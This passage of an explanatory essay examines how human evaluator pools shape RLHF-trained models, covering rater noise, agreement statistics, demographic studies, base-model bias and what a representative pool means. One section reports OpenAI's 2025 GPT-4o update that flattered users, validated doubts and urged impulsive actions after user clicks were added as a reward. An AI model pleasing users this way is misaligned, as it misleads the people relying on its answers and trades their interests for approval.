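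At least two kinds of evaluator would repeat a pick 68% of the time. One leans 80 to 20 on every pair (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The other has firm views on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). Every pick from the first evaluator gives some information about their preferences, while nearly two-thirds of the second evaluator's picks are noise. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish them, since all three picks would match 52% of the time in both cases.

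Weak preferences become useful when several people share them. If nine evaluators each lean 70 to 30 toward response A, their majority picks A about 90% of the time, although any one of them would often choose differently if asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead built its reward model only on "much better" judgments, which left 291 of the 673 judgments in which someone had preferred one of the replies.

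### When a whole pool is under strain

Averaging evaluators' judgments removes wavering only if the wavering differs from person to person. Evaluators who work for the same vendor may be tired or distressed at the same time, and for the same reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit for this. They focus less on ordinary fatigue than on the strain of reading disturbing material. They hypothesize that strained evaluators come to prefer replies that validate a user's feelings at once and put off giving advice.

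They use invented numbers to show how this could affect a model. Suppose strained evaluators make 20% of the picks, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47. Collecting more picks under the same conditions only measures the 53% more precisely. The reward gap is only about 0.12, but with β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective would make the odds of the comforting reply over the other 3.3 times what they would have been without the strain.

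Shared conditions also mean that a pool of evaluators provides less independent information than its size suggests. With evaluators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators. This makes any estimate of the bias less certain, though it doesn't make the bias itself larger.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from evaluators. Their evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they say there is little direct evidence from people who rank responses. The pilot would compare versions of one open model at three stages of training. It could show whether the model's replies have the predicted style, but not whether the evaluators' state caused it. A direct test would follow individual evaluators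 to see whether their picks change as their exposure to distressing material grows. Developers and vendors have the records for this, and they could also check for fatigue by comparing picks from the start and end of a shift.

### Reading agreement figures

Most developers judge the quality of their data by inter-annotator agreement, which they can measure without asking anyone the same question twice. But very different pools of evaluators can produce the same agreement rate. If every evaluator picks response A 80% of the time, two of them will agree 68% of the time. They will also agree 68% of the time if 80% of evaluators always pick A and 20% always pick B. Repeating the question would distinguish the two cases, because only evaluators in the first pool would change their picks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items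 in between, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost.

High agreement can also have more than one explanation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967, where 1 is perfect. Perhaps the question was clear and the responses plainly differed in quality, or perhaps the nine had similar backgrounds and outlooks, and a different nine would have agreed with each other just as closely but given different ratings. Ratings from people recruited another way would help distinguish these explanations.

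Low agreement doesn't prove that evaluators were careless, either. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with university degrees and accepted only those who got at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons right. Their average agreement was still only 67%.

Comparing agreement across subjects within one pool of judges is more informative. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the researchers also calculated kappa, the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Overall, kappa was (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. It was 0.50 for law and regulation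 and 0.35 for the arts. Since the experts came from one pool, the difference probably reflects the questions more than the people.

A model trained on these judgments might predict them with more than 71.4% accuracy, the figure the same researchers treat as a practical upper limit, because a model can match experts more often than they match one another. If 80% of experts prefer A in every pair, two experts agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. A reward model that predicts experts' choices about as well as their colleagues do may therefore still be able to learn more from those choices.

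## How much of the pool's values reaches the model

Even if a reward model learned everything it could from its evaluators' choices, the finished model would still get some of its values from elsewhere. Before evaluators see any responses, the model has learned from its pretraining text which opinions are common and how people usually defend them. The developer then instructs the evaluators, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's contractors to reward epistemic humility. The evaluators' own leanings affect the model where those instructions leave them a choice.

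Suppose an assistant nearly always recommends counseling when someone asks about divorce. The pretraining text may have contained thousands of advice columns that recommend it, the developer may have told evaluators to prefer cautious answers about family matters, or the evaluators themselves may believe in saving marriages. The assistant's answers would look the same in each case.

To isolate the evaluators' effect, researchers would have two groups of people, such as women and men, judge the same responses under the same instructions. They would train one copy of a model on each group's judgments, in equal amounts, and compare the copies. Because any two sets of people judge somewhat differently, they would also train copies on the judgments of randomly chosen groups. A difference between the women's and men's copies means little unless it is larger than the difference between the random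 groups' copies. Whoever scores the copies shouldn't share one group's tastes.

### Changing who judges

Ali, Zhao and colleagues came close to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gives 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering that was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Participants therefore had plenty to disagree about, and people who rated the same response gave it different ratings in about 85% of cases.

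Some of this disagreement followed demographic lines. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, not in probability. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic (odds of 1 to 1), a comparable man has odds of 0.82 to 1, or a 45% chance. Similarly, if a liberal or white participant has a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, the chance is about 56% for a comparable conservative and 59% for a comparable Black participant. Whether someone lived in Germany or the United States made no clear difference to any of the five ratings.

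The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings, with an equal number of ratings from each group being compared. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. They also changed how they turned ratings into training data while keeping the participants the same.

| What changed | Quality scored | Difference (points out of 100) |
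|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.4 lower |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 higher |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity | 4.4 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 lower |

GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness with a yes or no, so 5.0 points means five more responses in every hundred. Toxicity is an average score.

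DPO learns from which of two responses received the higher rating, so a group that rated everything a little more generously would produce the same training pairs. Higher or lower ratings alone therefore don't explain why the models differ. Either the groups ranked some responses differently, some groups gave more ties than others, or the difference between the models arose by chance.

Chance is hard to rule out as an explanation for these differences. The three group comparisons were statistically significant when Ali and colleagues pooled the seven models, but all seven had learned from the same people. If the people in one group happened to be unusual, the difference would appear in all seven models. The ethnicity comparison used at most 690 ratings from each side because there were only 138 Black participants. They don't report training on random groups of the same size, which would have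 shown how large a difference to expect by chance.

People within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings in all six groups. A model trained on women's ratings therefore reflects an average of conflicting judgments, and many women would disagree with it.

GPT-4o-mini's scores may also be biased. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but it could still rate emotional awareness more as a white liberal would than as a Black conservative would. If so, models trained on liberal or white ratings would score higher because their responses fit that bias. The models would still differ, but the difference would not mean that one group's feedback made them better at understanding emotions.

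Keeping every rating had a larger effect partly for a technical reason. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale, so there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority vote was therefore close to choosing one person's rating at random, and the results were similar. Majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random choice reduced it by 0.146. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, 53% more than majority vote. Keeping only the responses on which everyone agreed reduced it least, by 0.039, but this method had only about 15% of the responses to train on.

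Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. This is better evidence that disagreement contains useful information, because an average and a majority vote both leave one rating per response, but only the average reflects the minority's ratings. The five-point scale's 22% advantage over the binary one is harder to interpret, because the researchers made the binary version by dropping neutral ratings, which also left it with less data.

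The rule for combining ratings therefore affected toxicity more than whether women or men had supplied them. The developer chooses that rule, even when every rating comes from the pool. The algorithm mattered too. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to a prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average.

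It is unclear how far these results extend to commercial assistants. The seven models were small, and their safety restrictions had been removed, so their toxicity could fall further. Questions about gender also probably divide people more than most questions users ask.

### Leakage through neutral topics

Ali and colleagues found no sign that a group's leanings spread beyond the quality it had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't detectably change the model's emotional awareness. But evaluators might still pass on their politics or national outlook through judgments about everyday matters, where a developer wouldn't think to look. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one language model could pass a preference for owls to another through strings of numbers. If evaluators' traits can spread in a similar way, removing political topics from the training data won't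 keep their politics out of the model.

Researchers tested this on a small scale with PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies. They used only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects, and built about 600 comparisons each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, one on each country's comparisons. They then gave the copies questions from international opinion surveys and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answers matched each country's public opinion.

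The copies were not reliably closer to their own country's opinions. The American and British copies had an advantage of about 0.02 on their own countries, while the Mexican and Chilean copies did slightly worse on theirs, and all four differences were compatible with zero. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72).

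The researchers found slight differences in style. The American copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British one asked more questions. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier that tried to tell the two copies' texts apart was right 52.7% of the time. Its accuracy varied by almost 10 points between test runs, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing.

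This is weak evidence against leakage. Six hundred comparisons may be too few to teach even a tiny model anything about national outlook, and the survey data for Chile and Mexico covered fewer questions. A convincing test would use far more comparisons and a larger model, and would first show that the method can detect a trait deliberately put into the data.

### Who gains from pooled judgments

Developers usually train one model on everyone's judgments together, so a group's preferences may have little effect on the result even though its members took part. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün studied this with 5,000 simulated people, whom they call villagers, each with an age, income, education and personality based on US census figures and psychological surveys. The villagers' preferences about responses to ten everyday problems provided 50,000 training pairs for Llama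 3 8B, one of Meta's open models. Another copy of the same model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well responses from before and after training matched each villager's preferences.

Training helped less with social and relationship problems than with money and work problems, by 0.075. Villagers with more education gained more, but only on the social problems, and by just 0.0019 per unit of education. Age and income made no clear difference. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the education labels produced an effect as large, so the education effect is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. But each unit of education adds only about a fortieth of the gap between the two kinds of problems, and with so many data points even a trivial effect can be statistically significant.

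The villagers' preferences also came from a simulation, so they show what a language model predicts educated people would want. Berber and Oğuztüzün hid or scrambled the villagers' profiles to check whether the judge was reacting to them, and the pattern remained. That check can't show whether real people with more education would gain more. They say the simulated preferences still have to be validated against human data.

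### When users joined the pool

The experiments so far used models built for research. In April 2025, OpenAI changed whose judgments shaped a model the public was already using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

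OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. It believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If clicks count for a tenth of the total and the primary signal for the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.7. If clicks count for four-tenths, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and with a weak KL penalty even a small lead can make the model flatter people most of the time.

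Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of judgment OpenAI had just added to the training. InstructGPT's held-out test had a similar weakness, because the new evaluators came from the same vendors as the old ones. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before the release.

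The episode is good evidence that a pool's leanings can reach a deployed model, but it doesn't isolate their effect. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and called its explanation an early assessment. The task was also new, because users rated single answers to their own questions. Contractors might have rewarded flattery too if OpenAI had asked them to rate answers to their own problems.

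The clicks also don't show that users valued flattery, since people can enjoy a flattering answer and still not want an assistant that flatters them every day. OpenAI concluded within two days that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching. The following week, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

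### Auditing models from outside

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model with different evaluators, so they ask it survey questions and see whose answers its own resemble. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built one such test, OpinionQA, from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. According to Berber and Oğuztüzün's summary of the findings, language models leaned toward the views of people with more education and higher incomes. Developers have long since replaced those models. More recently, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Ali and colleagues, found that the preferences of 21 leading language models varied far less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

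Other researchers have since audited reward models, which are closer to the evaluators' choices. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open ones on OpinionQA and PRISM. She had each model score every possible answer to a survey question separately, then converted the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses for two responses. She then measured how far these probabilities were from a group's answers. For ordered answers, the measure counts how many steps along the scale the probability would have to move to match the group's answers. The alignment score is 1 for a perfect match, and 0.67 if a question has four answers and all the probability is one step away from where the group put it.

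How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on the model. For PRISM's participants as a whole, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the seven models tended to rank the groups in OpinionQA in a similar order, and they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This seems to contradict the 2023 finding on education, although reward models and the language models trained on them may have different leanings. Elle also found no evidence that prompting a reward model to take a group's perspective removed its biases.

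The similar rankings may partly come from the method. If a reward model gives four answers almost the same score, each gets a probability of about 25%, and the model will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Several reward models could then rank the groups alike without sharing any preferences among the answers.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used responses that PRISM's participants had scored, rather than survey questions. It measured how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the participant. The gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups was largest for religion, at 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. It was 3 to 8 points for both ethnicity and location, and 1 to 6 points for gender.

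The religion figures need particular care, because the largest gap among many groups, some of them small, can be wide by chance. One reward model's 10-point gap was not statistically significant. The gaps by ethnicity and location were significant for nearly all the models, but they don't have to come from a difference in values. Suppose two groups have the preferences that a reward model predicts, but one group picks the wrong response by mistake 20% of the time and the other 30%. The model will agree with the first group 80% of the time and with the second 70%. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, and asking harder or more contested questions could lower a group's agreement rate.

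Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect where evaluators live, since data-labeling work is concentrated in places where people speak English well and wages are low. This is a conjecture, because they have no records of who judged the training data. They do show that the choice of preference data affects the gap between locations. Two of the reward models started from the same base model but learned from different preference data, and the gap was 8.1 points for one and 5.1 for the other. But the datasets may have differed in their prompts and responses as well as in who judged them.

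### What the base model brings

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reversed Ali and colleagues' experiment by keeping the human judgments the same and changing the model that learned from them. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has leanings before it is trained on any comparisons.

They first examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked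 words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when they asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect how positively each model rates these words. The underlying language models showed the same differences, even the versions that had only been pretrained.

To see whether human judgments could remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs of different sizes, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because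 that team used a training method that preserves more of the base model.

Most comparisons probably provide little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. Someone who chooses the clearer of two explanations of a tax form gives no information about how a reward model should rank love and freedom, so the model keeps whatever leaning it had. If so, the base model will have the most influence on the questions that evaluators rarely judge. One-word answers are an extreme case, and longer responses could show smaller differences, although an earlier test with answers of several tokens gave similar results.

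Ali and colleagues' study was small by comparison. It included 510 men, so the gender comparison used at most 2,550 ratings from each gender. A pool that supplies hundreds of thousands of comparisons could change a model more, although detailed instructions from the developer would leave those evaluators less freedom to follow their own preferences.

### Tracing a skew to its source

In RLHF, the base model can influence the result twice. It shapes the reward model's scores, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its starting point. A released model that sounds like a particular group may therefore have learned this from its pretraining text, even if its evaluators were nothing like that group. The Chilean copy in the PRISM experiment was trained only on comparisons from people in Chile, but it was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean opinion. Someone who audited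 only that copy might have concluded that its evaluators were American or British.

Comparing a model before and after post-training narrows down where a skew could have come from. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Ryan and colleagues made this comparison and found that alignment had changed performance unequally for people in different places. But besides the pool's judgments, post-training includes the developer's instructions, example answers, choice of prompts and rule for combining judgments, and increasingly AI feedback. Any of these could produce a skew that the base model didn't have.

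Developers are better placed to find the cause, because they or their vendors can tell which evaluator made each comparison. Using data they already own, they could train one reward model on each of two groups' comparisons, train another pair on random halves of the same data, and check whether the first pair differs more. OpenAI had the data to do this in 2022, when it split InstructGPT's evaluators into five groups, but it published only how well the resulting reward models predicted choices overall. A more useful result would be a list of the prompts on which reward models trained on different groups score different responses highest.

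## What it means for a pool to be representative

When a model leans toward one group's views, critics often ask for a more representative evaluator pool. The developer first needs to choose a target population, the people whose values the pool is supposed to represent, such as the product's users or all adults in a country. The choice matters because a model also affects people who never use it. If landlords use an assistant to write to their tenants, a pool that matches the assistant's users may include few tenants.

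The word "representative" is ambiguous too. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace more than a century of arguments over it and find that it still has no single precise meaning. For evaluators, four meanings matter:

- The pool matches the population's demographics, such as its mix of ages, genders and incomes.
- The pool matches the population's opinions, so it splits as the population would on the questions it judges.
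- Each group's influence on training is in proportion to its share of the population.
- The finished model behaves as the population wants.

### How the four come apart

A pool can match a population's demographics without sharing its opinions. The Cooperative Election Study surveyed 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. For each adult drawn from census data, its researchers picked the most similar person available on the panel of YouGov, a polling company, based on traits such as gender and race. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared this matched sample, before any weighting, with the election results. The sample underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote across the states, with a typical error of 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for Kamala Harris. Trump's voters were probably less likely to join the panel or answer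 the survey than other people with the same traits. People paid to judge chatbot responses may likewise differ from others with the same demographics in ways that a census doesn't record.

A pool can also match a country's opinions on one question without matching its demographics. If a country is evenly split on abortion, a developer could match that split by recruiting 50 supporters and 50 opponents of abortion rights from one university town, but there is no reason to expect the pool to match the country on religion or good manners. A developer can't fix this by matching on everything, because ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 combinations, more than a pool of 1,000 people could cover. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to set up a congress representing all of humanity and finds that only the whole world would do.

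A group's influence on the model depends on how many comparisons it supplies and how the developer combines them with everyone else's. Suppose people over 60 make up 20% of both the population and the pool, but work fewer hours and supply only 5% of the comparisons. The developer could weight their comparisons to count for 20% of the total. Even then, training with a weak KL penalty could push the model toward whatever the other 80% prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes influence in proportion to group size a separate training goal, called population-proportional alignment.

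A pool can be representative in all these ways and still produce a model that many people don't want, because evaluators can only choose among the responses they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't express that preference if every response on offer is secular. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that when a model wrote four responses, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. They also had YouGov recruit nationally representative samples in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the range of values that the models' English answers covered.

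Forty contractors who don't resemble the wider population can still train a model to behave as that population wants when people want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone who asks for a recipe in metric units wants the right quantities.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer could draw evaluators at random from the target population, and everyone it picked agreed to take part. If half the population holds an opinion, the share of n evaluators who hold it will be within

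$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

of one half in 95% of draws. With 40 evaluators, about as many as InstructGPT had, the margin is about 15 points. The pool could easily split 65 to 35 on a question that divides the population evenly. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have two members in the pool on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.95^40, or 13%.

With 1,000 evaluators, the margin of error is about 3 points, and about 50 of the evaluators belong to the smaller group. That is enough to ensure the group is included, but the margin of error for its own opinion is still about 14 points. Measuring its opinion to within 3 points would take about 1,000 members, which means either drawing 20,000 people at random or recruiting more people from the group and giving each of them less weight in the total. The size of the population barely matters, so a thousand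 people are enough to measure opinion in a country of 300 million about as well as in one of 3 million.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't reduce this error. InstructGPT's hundreds of thousands of ranked pairs still came from the same small team.

Real pools aren't random samples, and making a pool larger doesn't correct for how people came to be in it. A chatbot might have 100 million users, half of whom like flattering answers. If 6% of those users click the feedback buttons and only 4% of the others do, the developer hears from 5 million people, of whom 60% like flattery. That estimate is 10 points too high, and it would be equally wrong with 50,000 or 50 million respondents if the two groups responded in the same proportion. A random sample of only 25 people would also have a typical error of about 10 points, so it would estimate this share about as accurately as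 the 5 million responses do.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave a formula for such errors in 2018:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ measures how divided the population is (0.5 for an even split), and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion. In the chatbot example, f is 0.05, the square root is about 4.4, and a correlation of only 0.046 produces the 10-point error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that ρ shrinks automatically as the population grows if the sample is random. If the sample isn't random, even a tiny correlation can make a large sample nearly worthless.

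Chooi applied the formula to the election survey. For estimating Trump's share, its 4,222 respondents in Texas provided about as much information as 19 randomly chosen voters, and its 88 respondents in Wyoming provided about as much as 17. These calculations include people who didn't vote, but the typical error was almost as large among confirmed voters.

The same thing happened in surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. The survey put uptake among American adults at 70% in late May 2021, when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that this kind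 of error doesn't show whether a survey is good for other purposes, such as following trends. That also applies to evaluators. If the same sort of people click every month, a developer can probably learn from their clicks whether an update made the model more or less popular, even if the clicks can't show how popular it is with everyone.

The same pool can also be badly biased on one quality and fine on another, because liking flattery may make someone more likely to click, while wanting correct arithmetic probably doesn't. Most evaluators have signed themselves up. For surveys in general, Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that samples recruited this way had about twice the average error of panels recruited at random.

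### What PRISM found

Researchers can test how much the choice of people matters if they know who gave each judgment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific for this purpose. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They included a British and an American sample of at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. A random sample of 300 would measure an evenly divided opinion to within about 6 percentage points, but these samples were made up of Prolific's volunteers, and Kirk and colleagues found that even the matched traits differed somewhat from the census.

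Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Then 1,396 of the 1,500 held conversations, normally six each: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something people around them disagreed on. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made a reply good, and continued with the model they had scored highest. The 8,011 conversations are linked to anonymous profiles, so anyone can assemble a different pool from the same participants and see how the results change.

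The models' ranking changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2, second overall, fell four places among American participants. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this was probably chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. The regional groups outside Britain and the United States can't have been much larger than that on average.

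In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group from the American sample, selected the model with the group's highest average score, and checked how other people had scored it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. A hundred men made worse choices for the sample as a whole than a hundred people drawn from all of it.

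However, a hundred white participants made slightly better choices for the whole sample than a representative hundred did, but worse choices for people who weren't white. Most of the sample was white, so its average score mainly reflected white participants' preferences. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would conclude that the all-white pool was better. No pool could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was American participants' top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

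PRISM's models are now old, but *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, also found differences between groups. In it, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models, again on subjects they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a shift of one or two places may mean little. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants and so benefits if developers think they need a varied pool.

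### What evaluators are there to do

Even a large difference between groups doesn't always call for a representative pool. Coyne argues the need for one depends on which of three roles the evaluators have. They can extend the developer's judgment, answering as the developer would if it had time to look at every case. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which means the developer has reason to accept their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees with it.

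Suppose evaluators are asked whether a dose of medicine is safe. They can extend the developer's judgment only if the developer knows the answer, and giving them authority over the answer makes no sense because a vote can't make a dose safe. The developer needs evidence, and a representative pool could be a poor source of it. If 1,000 ordinary adults judge independently, and each has a 45% chance of choosing the correct one of two answers, the majority will be right less than 0.1% of the time. If five pharmacists also judge independently, and each is right 90% of the time, their majority will be right about 99% of the time.

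Whether a joke is offensive is a different kind of question, because the answer depends partly on what people think of the joke. A developer could have evaluators apply its own standards, and Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. But to find out whether a community finds the joke offensive, the developer needs evidence about that community, such as a sample whose opinions match the community's. It should keep the percentage who find the joke offensive, not only the majority's verdict.

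Suppose, though, that the joke is about a group that makes up 5% of the population. A representative pool of 40 would contain two of its members on average and sometimes none, and the others might not see why the joke hurts. Coyne therefore separates diversity from representation. To discover what could harm people, a developer needs evaluators from many different situations, with small groups making up more of the pool than they do of the population. To estimate what the public thinks, it needs evaluators in proportion to the population, or it has to weight their answers. Authority doesn't fit either purpose well. The public might decide that an assistant may tell the joke, but that decision wouldn't stop the joke from offending the people it is about.

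Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong. Facts about medical risks and evidence about public opinion could help an assistant answer, but they don't settle whether it should take a side, set out the main positions or decline to answer. If evaluators extend the developer's judgment, a few people at one company decide this for everyone who uses the product. Coyne recommends authority for deciding whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. Although that question has a correct answer, he thinks the public should have a say in whether a model answers or refuses. The case for authority seems at least as strong for abortion, where people would disagree even if they had all the facts.

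The requirements for a pool are strictest when its judgments are meant to carry authority. Coyne thinks nobody gains authority over others just by being hired to judge responses. The evaluators would have to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. Random selection has an advantage over matching traits because it gives everyone a known chance of having a say and nobody has to decide which traits matter. But a developer keeps the authority for itself if it recruits such a pool, screens out people who disagree with its staff and overrules the verdicts it dislikes. Coyne warns that it could still use the pool to deflect blame.

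### The argument for representative pools

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers define a target population and use quotas to recruit a pool of evaluators who reflect its diversity. The argument for this has four premises: the pool shapes the model, the pool differs from the people the model affects, no group's view is privileged on questions of value, and the people affected have a claim to be counted.

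**The pool shapes the model.** The base model and the developer's instructions shape it too, so changing the pool might achieve little. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how accurately and evenly models reproduced the values that people in different countries report. Training on preferences brought no systematic improvement in either, even when the preferences came from people rather than a GPT model. This shows only that human feedback isn't enough by itself, because the study didn't test whether a representative pool does better than an unrepresentative one. Ali and colleagues did vary the people, and their models differed somewhat, although chance may explain part of the gap. The pool therefore plausibly shapes the model on questions where evaluators give enough judgments to outweigh the base model's leanings, but that doesn't justify relying on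 the pool alone.

Existing pools clearly differ in age, education and nationality from the people a model affects, but that matters only if those people would have judged differently. Sometimes different groups judge alike. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), political groups, age groups and both genders ranked models by persuasiveness in almost the same order. Agreement with the overall ranking, where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.93 in every age group up to 70. A developer who only wanted to know which model was most persuasive could have asked almost any of these groups.

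Yet individuals in that study often disagreed about particular items. Their disagreements averaged out in the rankings, but reward models learn from the particular items. As with InstructGPT's held-out evaluators, overall agreement can also hide disputes over a few prompts, so whether people from outside the pool would choose the same responses needs checking subject by subject. Where they would, a more representative pool would add cost and change little.

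**No group's view is privileged on questions of value.** People are most likely to reject this premise. Most of a population may hold a cruel or badly informed view, and a representative pool would pass it on to the model. If 70% of a country disapproves of interfaith marriage, for example, a representative pool might train an assistant to talk couples out of it. Kirk and colleagues similarly worry that people's preferences can conflict with other people's interests and even with their own.

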